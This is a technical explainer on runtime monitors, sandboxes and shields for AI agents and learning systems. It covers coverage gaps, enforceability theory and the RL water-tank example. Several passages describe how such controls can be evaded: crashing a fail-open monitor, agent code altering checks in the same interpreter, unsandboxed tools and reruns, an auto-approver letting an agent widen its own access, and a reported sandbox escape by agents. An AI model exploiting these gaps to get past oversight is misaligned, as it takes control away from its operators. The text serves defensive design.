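A monitor that allows actions when it crashes "fails open", and one that blocks them "fails closed". Suppose a monitor is down 1% of the time, at random, but otherwise makes no mistakes. If it fails open, it misses 1% of violations, and if it fails closed, it wrongly blocks 1% of permitted actions. A monitor that fails open can miss more violations than this when outages aren't random, because an attacker who finds an input that crashes it can disable it at will.

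Developers can easily build a monitor that fails open by accident. A Claude Code hook that crashes normally ends without the exit code that cancels a call, so the call goes ahead. An earlier version of Microsoft's software denied access if an error occurred while it was evaluating the rules. But if a developer forgot to load any rules, it allowed everything, and its dashboard still listed the agent as "governed". The usual remedy is to forbid everything by default and list what is permitted, so that a forgotten rule blocks an action and somebody notices.

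A monitor that reports only after an action has run doesn't enforce a rule on that action. It may still prevent the next violation, for example by cancelling the assistant's bank key after the first payment over the cap. This works reasonably well when each violation is small, but not when the first may do all the harm, as with an email containing personal data.

### Where deployed systems put the check

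Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, now in public preview, is a standard for adding checks to a harness, and it comes with software that runs them. The harness can consult the software at eight points: when a session starts and ends, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. Each time, the harness sends the software a snapshot of the current situation. The software applies the developer's rules and returns a verdict, which can be to allow, warn, deny, refer the action to a person or substitute an altered version. In one of Microsoft's examples, an email agent is not allowed to email anyone outside the organisation. Before `send_email` runs, the software checks the recipient and returns "deny" if they are outside it.

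The harness has to do the blocking, so coverage depends on it requesting a verdict before every tool call and enforcing the result. The software also keeps no state between calls, so for the transfer cap the harness has to put the day's total in the snapshot. If the harness took that total from the model's own summary of the conversation, the model could influence whether the cap applied. But keeping no state makes the software easier to test, since the same rules and inputs always give the same verdict. It also fails closed, returning "deny" after an error, and Microsoft requires the harness to block a referred action when no approval system is available.

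How well a harness resists tampering depends on where it runs. The specification is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, the program that runs both the agent's software and the checks. This may be enough for an agent that can only propose tool calls, but an agent that can run its own code inside the same program might be able to alter the checks. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent and its checks in a separate container, a closed-off environment. This protects everything outside the container, but not the checks inside it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* puts the toolkit between the agent and the servers that run its tools, which looks stronger, provided the toolkit runs where the agent can't reach it.

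Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a shell command can reach. The limits also apply to any programs the command starts, so a harmless-looking command can't get around them by launching something else. This protects well against tampering, but Anthropic's documentation lists large gaps in coverage. The sandbox is off by default. It applies only to shell commands, so Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks and connections to other software. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

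Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or another model decides, Claude Code refuses, or the command runs without approval. A rule that already permits the command also permits the rerun. Administrators can turn off these reruns. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container so that its tools and hooks are behind the same boundary.

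The original version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no program outside was authorized to let it out. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic later kept only code execution inside and moved the agent loop outside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem.

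Red Hat uses the operating system in a similar way in OpenShell, an open-source project it develops with Nvidia and others. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* describes a developer preview in which the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts which files, system calls and network connections an agent can use. Every agent starts with no outside connections. When OpenShell refuses a connection, it reports the missing rule to the agent, which can propose a narrow addition. A developer approves or rejects the proposal from outside the sandbox. In an optional mode, a program automatically approves low-risk proposals after four tests, one of which checks whether the change would let a program use credentials somewhere new. The approving program is part of the monitor, and an error in its tests could let an agent widen its own access.

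OpenShell meets the coverage condition for files and network connections more fully than Claude Code's default sandbox. Red Hat's claim that an agent can't bypass controls in the kernel is too strong, because kernels have bugs, and OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox in July. A kernel doesn't meet the size condition either. Linux has millions of lines of code, far more than the operating system Anderson thought too big to verify. Its users rely instead on years of attacks and repairs, which are weaker evidence than a complete test but still valuable. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter Anthropic had written itself.

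None of these operating-system limits would enforce the 500-dollar cap. OpenShell can let an agent read from a web address and forbid it to delete anything there, but it decides based on the address, the type of request and the headers. A payment request would normally carry the amount in its body, so payments of 180 and 600 dollars would look the same to OpenShell. A check on the tool call can read the amount, but it can't stop a script that contacts the bank directly. A developer can handle both problems by using the sandbox to block every route to the bank except the payment tool, and checking the cap before that tool runs.

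## Which rules a monitor can check and which it can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all three of Anderson's conditions can't enforce every rule. If it can only allow or block actions, it can stop the assistant from paying the plumber twice, but it can't make the assistant send the confirmation email the user also asked for. Which rules a monitor can enforce depends on what else it can do to an action and which events it can prevent.

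### Safety and liveness

Most of the rules so far divide traces into a compliant set, *P*, and a non-compliant one. The theory allows infinite traces as an idealisation of programs, such as web servers, that have no planned end.

A *safety property* rules out some bad event. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning, called a *bad prefix*, that no continuation can bring back into *P*. Under the revocation rule, the user revoking access and the assistant then sending an email form a bad prefix, because no later action can unsend the email. The transfer cap is a safety property too.

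A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation in *P*. One example is the rule "The assistant eventually confirms every payment by email." An assistant with forty unconfirmed payments could still confirm them all later, so no finite trace shows that it has broken the rule.

Many everyday rules combine safety and liveness. "Pay this invoice exactly once" means "at most once", which is safety, and "at least once", which is liveness. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1987 that every rule about single traces can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. A deadline can turn liveness into safety. If the assistant must confirm each payment within its next ten actions, a payment followed by ten actions that don't confirm it is a bad prefix.

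Some rules can't be judged from a single trace. Suppose the user wants a shared calendar to reveal nothing about private medical appointments, and the assistant marks Tuesday afternoon as busy. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the calendar would have shown without the appointment, which the trace doesn't contain. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks actually enforce a different rule, one that can be judged from a single trace and is strict enough to prevent the leak. For example, "Write nothing to the shared calendar after reading the medical file" would prevent this leak, but it would also block many harmless calendar entries.

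### Satisfied, violated or not yet known

Runtime verification checks one run of a program against a rule. Unlike methods that examine every possible run in advance, it doesn't need a complete model of the program, so it suits language models well.

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart describe monitors that read a growing trace and return one of three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every continuation of the trace complies with the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A program translates the rule into a state machine that reaches a definite verdict as soon as the trace determines one. These machines are usually small. Almost all of those built for a well-known collection of real-world rules had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

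For the rule "The user approves the budget, and the assistant makes no transfer before that," a monitor's verdict starts as inconclusive. The verdict becomes permanently false if a transfer comes first, or permanently true if the approval does. If neither ever happens, the run breaks the rule, but the monitor keeps returning "inconclusive" forever, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor can still usefully check it, and Bauer and colleagues call the belief that monitoring suits only safety properties misleading.

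For the revocation rule, the monitor can return "false" but never "true", as long as the user might still revoke access and the assistant might still send something.

The monitor can never conclude that the confirmation rule has been satisfied or violated. After any finite trace, the assistant could still comply by confirming every outstanding payment and making no more, or break the rule by making another payment and never confirming it. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), by the same three researchers, makes this point about requests and acknowledgements, and splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". While a payment awaits its confirmation, the verdict would be "presumably false", which is a good reason to send somebody a reminder but doesn't prove a violation. The verdict would change to "presumably true" once the confirmation email went out.

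All this assumes the monitor sees the whole trace. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define the verdict by what a particular observer has been able to learn, so a monitor with a partial view may have to return "inconclusive" where one with a full view could reach a verdict. If the user can revoke access by phone and the monitor reads only tool calls, it can't detect that the agent sent an email after access was revoked.

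A monitor's verdict doesn't prevent a violation by itself. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) distinguishes between monitors that only report violations, monitors that repair the damage afterwards, and enforcers, which sit between the program and its environment and act before a violation happens. The rest of this section is about enforcers.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the program

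Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and end the program if its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems fit this description. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and the argument takes three steps:

1. The monitor sees one run, so the rule has to judge each run by itself. This excludes the calendar rule.
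2. The monitor doesn't know what the program will do next. If the trace so far breaks the rule as it stands, the program might halt right there, so the monitor has to prevent that trace even if a later action would have put things right.
3. The monitor has to step in after a finite number of actions, so every violation must show up at some finite point.

Together these conditions define a safety property. The confirmation rule has a problem at step 2. If the assistant crashes just after a payment, nobody will ever confirm it, so a monitor could guarantee the rule only by forbidding all payments.

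Schneider called the machine that does this a *security automaton*. For the revocation rule, it needs two states, "active" and "revoked". Ordinary actions leave the active state unchanged, and a revocation moves the machine to the revoked state, which has no transition for sending. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the current state has a transition for that step, and ends the program if it doesn't. Schneider's own example, which forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, has the same structure. The transfer cap needs many more states because the running total can take many values, but a program can store the total as a number instead of listing every state.

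Several of these monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules, because they can only stop the program. The Android components that Riganelli and colleagues analysed interfered with each other because they changed what the apps did.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor gains if it can do more than stop the program. Their *edit automaton* receives the program's actions one at a time. It can pass an action on, suppress it, insert actions of its own, or halt the program. They judge any such monitor by two standards:

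- *Soundness*: the actions that come out of the monitor always obey the rule.
- *Transparency*: if the program's own actions already obey the rule, the monitor preserves their meaning.

Soundness means missing no violations, and transparency means never blocking anything in a run that would have complied anyway. As with the two error rates, it is hard to achieve both at once.

One of the paper's examples is the San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without showing a ticket, a monitor that can only stop the passenger can't enforce the rule correctly, because the passenger may be about to show it. A monitor that can insert actions can add "show the driver" immediately. If the passenger then shows the ticket again, this does no harm, because showing it twice counts the same as showing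 it once.

How much these extra powers add depends on how strictly one reads "preserves their meaning". On the strict reading, the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, on this reading, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program may propose any sequence of actions. Suppose a trace breaks the rule but has a compliant continuation. The monitor must alter the trace in case the run ends there, but if the run continues and complies, the monitor has altered a compliant run, which the strict reading forbids.

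The looser reading only requires the final output to be equivalent to what the program proposed. Under this reading, an edit automaton can enforce any rule on finite runs, as long as a program can decide whether a given run complies. The automaton holds back every action until the sequence it is holding complies, then releases them all. Under the confirmation rule, the monitor holds the $180 transfer until the assistant proposes the confirmation email, then releases the transfer followed by the email. If the assistant never proposes the email, the monitor never releases the transfer.

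Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, put monitors of this type between a simulated water-treatment plant and its controllers. The monitors suppress wrong commands and issue correct ones when a controller fails to. The researchers tested them with five pieces of malware. Supplying a missing command is easier in a plant because a correctness rule can specify which command should come next, whereas a monitor for an office assistant would have to compose a missing email itself.

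Holding actions back also assumes that the program can continue without their results. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict reading for interactive programs that need an action to return a value before they continue. An agent is such a program, because the harness normally gives the model the bank's reply before the model chooses its next step. The monitor could tell the model that the transfer is in a queue. But if the confirmation email has to quote the bank's reference number, the model can't write the email until the bank replies, and the monitor won't release the transfer until it sees the email. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) repeats a similar warning from Ligatti's later work, that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait to see what the program does with the answer, and then decide not to send it.

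### Events a monitor can only watch

Stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. For this reason, some safety properties are also out of reach, as Schneider had already noticed. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made the point precise by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
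- The system must deliver on every request within three time units.

The login rule and the delivery rule are both safety properties, since each violation shows up at a definite moment and is then final. A monitor can enforce the login rule because, although it can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, it can observe both and refuse logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because the passing of time is what completes the violation. In general, a monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the event that makes a violation final.

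The assistant's revocation rule passes this test. The monitor can't control when the user revokes access, but it can block the emails that come afterwards. "Confirm each payment within an hour" fails the test, but "confirm each payment within the next ten actions" passes, because if the payment is still unconfirmed by the tenth action, the monitor can refuse any action except the confirmation. So a developer who can choose how to state a deadline should state it as a number of actions.

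A monitor can't always enforce even the transfer cap. Suppose the assistant has sent the plumber 450 dollars this morning, and a standing order pays out another 100 at noon. The bank makes that payment without a tool call, so the monitor can detect that the total has passed 500 dollars but can't prevent it. To keep to the cap, the monitor would have had to plan for the standing order and limit the morning's transfers to 400 dollars.

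Khoury and Hallé add that a monitor may be able to prevent an action but not perform it, or the reverse. It can stop a program from decrypting a file, but may not have the key to decrypt it. It can insert a delay before the program handles a request, but can't undo a delay that has already occurred.

### Checks before an irreversible tool call

Ray adapts these results to agents. His monitor, which he calls a gate, examines each proposed tool call and must immediately allow it, block it or substitute another. After a block the agent continues, whereas Schneider's monitor would end the run. An allowed action can't be undone. Ray uses the strict reading of transparency, which requires the monitor to let each proposal through unchanged as soon as it arrives, as long as the agent's proposals comply.

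The theorem concerns deterministic monitors with a certain kind of memory, namely a fixed number of states, a few stored values and running totals, such as one for each recipient. (Ray restricts how rules can use the totals, because with more freedom no program could always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything.) Call a finite trace *good* if it doesn't contain a bad prefix. Such a monitor can enforce a rule, soundly and transparently, if and only if

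- the rule is a safety property, and
- a machine with the same kind of memory can recognise exactly the good traces.

(The rule must also permit at least one trace.)

Ray shows that these conditions are enough by constructing a monitor that runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the machine into a bad state. The monitor is sound because an agent can break a safety property only by completing a bad prefix, and the monitor blocks any action that would complete one. It is also transparent because a compliant run never takes the machine into a bad state, so the monitor never blocks it.

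The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a monitor enforces some rule soundly and transparently, but the rule isn't a safety property. Then some violating trace *x* has no bad prefix, which means that every finite beginning of *x* is also the beginning of some compliant trace. Let an agent propose the actions of *x* one by one. At each step, the history and the proposed action are the same as in some compliant run, where transparency requires the monitor to allow the action. The monitor bases its decision only on the history, the proposal and facts about them, which are the same in both runs, so it allows the action here too. It therefore allows the whole of *x* and the agent breaks the rule, which contradicts soundness.

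The memory condition follows because the monitor can also be used to recognise good traces. It accepts a finite trace if it allows every step, and rejects the trace as soon as it does anything else.

The theorem also applies to a monitor that chooses at random. Transparency would require the monitor to allow each action of *x* with probability one, so it would allow the whole of *x* with probability one.

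### Why the monitor can't guarantee the confirmation

For the confirmation rule, *x* is a payment followed forever by other actions, none of them a confirmation. If the monitor blocks the payment when the assistant proposes it, it may be interfering with an assistant that was about to confirm. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is gone and the rule has been broken. Substitution doesn't help, since a different action would alter a compliant run and an equivalent payment would create the same problem. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's monitor can't do that because it has to decide immediately.

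A harness can still hold a proposed payment in a queue for any length of time. The theorem applies when the delay itself counts as interference. A delay may not matter much for a plumber's invoice, but it does for a purchase at a price that expires in a minute.

A developer who can't accept delays can settle for a related safety property. Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. Similarly, after a payment, a monitor could block every other action until the assistant proposes the confirmation email. This doesn't guarantee the email, because the assistant could still stop altogether, but it prevents the assistant from moving on to other work without proposing it. The developer could also replace the plain transfer tool with one that makes the payment and then sends the email. The email can still fail, but sending it no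 longer depends on the model.

A written instruction to confirm each payment by email can prompt the model to send the confirmation, which a monitor cannot do by blocking actions. The monitor then catches the cases where the model continues before sending it.

### The daily cap, step by step

The cap satisfies both of Ray's conditions. It is a safety property, and a machine can recognise the good traces by storing one total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is 500 dollars and the assistant proposes four transfers to the plumber on the same day, of 200, 250, 100 and 50 dollars:

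| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | Allow |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | Allow |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | Block |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | Allow |

The blocked transfer adds nothing to the total because the monitor counts only money that has moved. If it instead added each amount when the assistant proposed the transfer, the total would be 550 dollars after the third transfer, and the monitor would then block the fourth even though the plumber had received only 450 dollars.

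Transparency requires Ray's monitor to allow the fourth transfer. The monitor bases its decision on the transfers that actually happened, so the blocked 100 dollars doesn't count, and transfers of 200, 250 and 50 dollars comply with the cap. Schneider's monitor would have ended the run at the third proposal. Both monitors enforce the cap, but Ray's lets the assistant continue its work.

The monitor could also have replaced the transfer of 100 with one of 50, though whether a partial payment is better than none depends on the invoice. Ray shows that such substitutions don't increase the range of rules a monitor can enforce, but they can make it less disruptive.

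### What the theorem takes for granted

Ray's guarantee depends on a fixed set of facts that the monitor receives and the theorem assumes are correct. For the cap, these are the recipient, the amount and the date. If the plumber has two bank accounts and the monitor treats them as two recipients, it will allow 500 dollars to each. The theorem still holds, but the monitor is enforcing a cap per account, which isn't what the user meant.

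The theorem also assumes that a block has no consequences. In practice, a block takes time, the model usually learns of it, and the agent may try something else. None of this lets a forbidden transfer through, because the monitor also checks the next proposal, but the block can affect whether the agent finishes the task.

Even the personal-data rule would be easy to apply if the monitor always received a correct answer about whether an email contains personal data. It would need only that answer and the list of approved recipients, with no memory of earlier emails. In practice, the answer comes from a fallible judge. If the judge misses personal data in an email, the monitor will let the email through even though it applied its rule correctly.

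## Shields that block actions before danger becomes unavoidable

If a standing order will pay out 100 dollars at noon, a monitor enforcing the 500-dollar cap has to stop the morning's transfers at 400, before any of them breaks the rule. To do this, it needs information that isn't in the rule about what the bank will do later that day.

Moving machines constantly risk reaching a point where they can no longer avoid a crash. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. A monitor that steps in only when the next action would cause a crash will step in too late for braking to help.

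A *shield* is a monitor that blocks any action that could lead to a situation where a later violation can't be prevented. Engineers compute it from the rule and an environment model, a simplified description of how the world can respond to each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build a shield around a program that is still learning.

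The program, called an agent, learns by reinforcement learning. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its policy, the way it chooses actions, to collect more reward. The agent has to try an action to find out how much reward it brings, and some actions are disastrous. Developers often subtract reward for unsafe actions, but the agent still has to take an unsafe action before it can learn to avoid it, and it isn't guaranteed to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore have the shield enforce the rules that must hold from the first step, while the agent looks for the best policy those rules allow.

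### The water tank

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inflow valve is open, and none when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The learner has to discover how to operate the valve so that the heater uses little energy.

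The construction starts by stating the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. This rule needs two of them. G means "always", so G *p* holds if *p* is true now and at every later step. X means "at the next step", so XX *p* holds if *p* is true two steps from now. With one step per second, the rule has four parts, all of which must hold:

- G (level > 0)
- G (level < 100)
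- G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The third line requires that whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. The fourth line requires the same for opening. The whole rule is a safety property.

A program then translates the rule into a state machine, or automaton, which tracks the valve's position and how much longer it must stay there. A second automaton is the environment model. It counts in whole litres, so a tank at 50 litres can go to 50, 51 or 52 in the next second if the valve is open, and to 49 or 50 if it is closed. The model has to include everything the real tank might do, but it doesn't include how likely each change is.

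Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states. One player controls the valve, and the other is the environment, which chooses how much water flows within the model's limits. The valve player loses as soon as the rule is broken. A strategy that wins against an environment trying to break the rule also works under ordinary household use.

### Computing which states are dangerous

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the method, calls a state dangerous if the environment can force a violation from there whatever the agent does. A program finds these states by working backwards. It starts with a list of the states that already break the rule, then repeatedly adds every state in which each available action might lead to a state on the list, until none remain to be added. The running time is proportional to the size of the game.

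For overflow, the computation goes like this:

1. The list starts with a tank at 100 litres.
2. The program adds tanks at 98 or 99 litres whose valve has to stay open for at least one more second. In that second 2 litres may flow in and none out, and closing the valve early would break the rule too.
3. It adds tanks at 96 or 97 litres whose valve has to stay open for two more seconds.
4. It finds nothing more to add, because a closed valve can stay closed.

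The states that never get onto the list form the *winning region*, *W*, from which the agent can keep to the rule forever. The shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the game in *W*. In symbols, when the game is in state *g* and the latest observation is *l*, the shield permits the set

{ *a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W* }

where δ gives the state that follows action *a*.

Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 litres with two seconds still to go, which is on the list, so the shield forbids it. At 93 litres even the worst case stays below 100:

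| Level when the valve opens | Worst case after 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |

The limit of 93 litres is derived from the tank's capacity, the three seconds the valve must stay open and the greatest possible inflow (93 + 3 × 2 = 99), rather than stated in the rule. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 94, or even at 97. Two seconds after an opening at 94, the tank could hold 98 litres with the valve due to stay open for another second, and every choice would then risk breaking the rule.

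The same reasoning applies when the tank is low. The tank may lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again, so the shield lets the agent close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres.

### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields have two properties, which they call correctness and minimum interference.

A shield is correct if the agent never breaks the rule, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. The run starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action that keeps the run inside whatever the environment does. Otherwise the program would have listed that state as dangerous. So the shield always has an action to permit, and the run never leaves the region. This holds however the learner chooses its actions, so it covers an untrained network as well as a good one. If the starting state is dangerous,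 no shield exists, and the developer has to relax the rule or change the system.

Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. The proof shows that, in at least one environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, a blocked action would carry some chance of a later violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore lose its guarantee.

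However, "minimum" is relative to the model. At 94 litres, the shield stops the valve from opening even if somebody is running a bath and an overflow is very unlikely. If the developer could establish that the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, the limit would rise to 95 litres. A shield also isn't transparent in Ray's sense, because it always stops the valve from opening at 94 litres, even though opening it would often cause no overflow.

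### Offering a list or replacing the choice

A developer can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it with a safe action if it is unsafe. Many papers call these pre-shields and post-shields, but some use the same names for shields applied during training and after it. Both kinds rely on the same winning region, so they are equally safe.

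A shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions leaves the final choice to the learner, which has more information about the task. But not every learning algorithm can accept such a list. A post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them, works with any agent, including one that can't be retrained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

Choosing a substitute for an unsafe action is difficult because the shield has no information about the agent's goal. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, and describe the best choice as an open problem. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one itself only if every ranked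 action is unsafe.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares offering an agent only safe actions, moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and replacing it with a random safe one. The agents had to balance a pendulum and steady a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three methods kept the agents safe. Random replacement earned the most reward on average, even though offering only safe actions interferes less with the agent's decision. These are two small control tasks, and random replacement seems much less promising for an agent that sends email.

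### Learners that depend on their shield

A learner whose mistakes the shield corrects may never learn to act safely without it. Suppose the learner proposes opening the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed, and the learner receives a reward. If it credits the reward to its own proposal, it learns that opening the valve at 95 is a good idea. Recording a penalty instead discourages the proposal, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case. A learner that chooses from a list of safe actions has a similar problem, since it never tries opening the valve at 95 and so never learns that this is unsafe.

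*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured this dependence in a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield was probabilistic, blocking moves whose estimated risk of a collision was too high. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
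| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalties for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Looser shield and penalties for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

How the agent had trained made little difference when the shield was on. When it was off, the agents that had trained behind a shield did clearly worse, and penalties closed less than half of the gap. The penalties may have fallen short because they were given for moves that might lead to a collision later, so the agent had trouble connecting them with the collision itself.

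Developers who plan to keep the shield on should generally train the agent with it, and those who plan to remove it should train without it. In the same study, a simpler agent that had trained with a shield won 96 of 100 shielded games, while one that had trained without it won 54. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) also found that agents did better if they had trained under their shield than if it was added afterwards, because a policy learned without the shield may conflict with it. Companies that deploy language models often can't make this choice, since they write their rules after somebody else has trained the model.

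### Tests in games and simulations

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on four kinds of task:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds |
| Simulated car driving around a block | No crashes into a wall | 2 seconds |
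| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without having rescued a diver | Not reported |
| Water tank | The four-part rule above | Under 1 second |

The agents with shields broke no rules. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, the shielded agent reached the top reward, but an agent with large penalties and no shield never did. The shielded agents also learned faster in most tasks, presumably because they spent no time on disasters. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score.

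The absence of violations is the least informative of these results, because it follows from the proof whenever the model fits the simulator. The tests also show that a shield can take little computation in a small world and needn't slow learning. But details of the setup mattered on the larger grid, where only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path. The other shielded agents learned a worse one.

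Later tests also found that agents without shields often stay unsafe even when they perform well. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety rules for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents broke most of them. A shield that used the game's emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer, though it can miss dangers beyond that limit. In one test from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward on a slippery path beside lava but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

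An agent trained without a shield can sometimes end up performing about as well as a shielded one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated delivery drone that shares its airspace with another drone. The shield was designed on the assumption that the other drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and soon learned to deliver its package. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions and much more training. That may be acceptable if collisions during training do no harm, as in a simulator.

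The harder problem is computing shields for large worlds. Cano and colleagues compared three ways of computing shields for a simulated vehicle with limits on its speed, its acceleration and the rate at which its acceleration changes. A limit on acceleration involves three successive positions, so the shield has to remember the first two, and the next action produces the third. Each further limit of this kind adds another position to remember, which multiplies the number of cases.

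The baseline method stores every position that the rule mentions. A more direct method stores one fewer position, and Cano and colleagues prove that no method can always store fewer than that. Their iterative method handles the speed limit first and discards the hopeless cases before handling acceleration. With a 60-second limit on a laptop, the baseline finished 6 of 10 test cases, the direct method 8 and the iterative method 9. On one of the larger grids, the direct method took 48.1 seconds and the iterative method 19.1, while the baseline ran out of time.

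The case that all three methods failed to solve used the same grid as one that the iterative method solved in 24.3 seconds. In the unsolved case, the vehicle could go somewhat faster, and three of its four limits were a little looser. So it is hard to tell in advance whether a shield is practical to compute.

### Rules that change during a run

A shield is built for one rule, and computing a new one for a different rule takes time. Corsi and colleagues studied a robot that crosses unknown ground and sees only a small square around itself, so the obstacles it has to avoid change as it moves. With the coarsest grid, the square has 400 cells, each with or without an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

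They instead prepare one shield per cell, as though that cell held the only obstacle. At run time, a program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave the robot with no action, for example if one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. Schneider's monitors never have this problem, because each can always end the program. Corsi and colleagues' program marks such a position as dangerous and works backwards from it, as in the water tank example. This is quicker than starting again because most of the work is already done.

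The robot also has to stay safe when it switches from one shield to the next. The program treats everything beyond the visible square as an obstacle, so the robot never makes a move that would force it into an area it hasn't seen. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's position, the robot follows the old shield until a newer one has a safe action. Following the old shield is safe only if the obstacles don't move.

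In 70 random tasks on each of three grids, the method was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield at every step. Preparation took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average, which is slow because the modeled robot moves in steps of a tenth of a second. The robot never hit anything, but it sometimes got stuck.

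Cautious shields can also leave groups of agents stuck. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes robots that wait at the border between two shields because neither shield has information about what the robot on the other side will do. The paper's method merges the shields when robots come close and splits them again afterwards.

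### When the environment model is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on the environment model being accurate. If a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can take the tank to 102, and the shield will still permit it because its model uses the old pump's flow rate.

When the tank does something the model rules out, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", in which the valve player has won whatever happens next. This makes sense in a proof, because the shield's guarantee covers only tanks that fit the model. But a shield that follows the construction exactly will permit every action once something has gone wrong in this way.

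A developer can add a fallback for this case, such as braking a car or landing a drone. Krasowski and colleagues also describe systems with a separate monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows. In the tank, this monitor would detect the new pump when the level rose from 93 to 96 litres in one second. The fallback could then close the valve early, which breaks the three-second rule but keeps the water in the tank. The comparison comes too late in a system where the first deviation from the model causes the damage.

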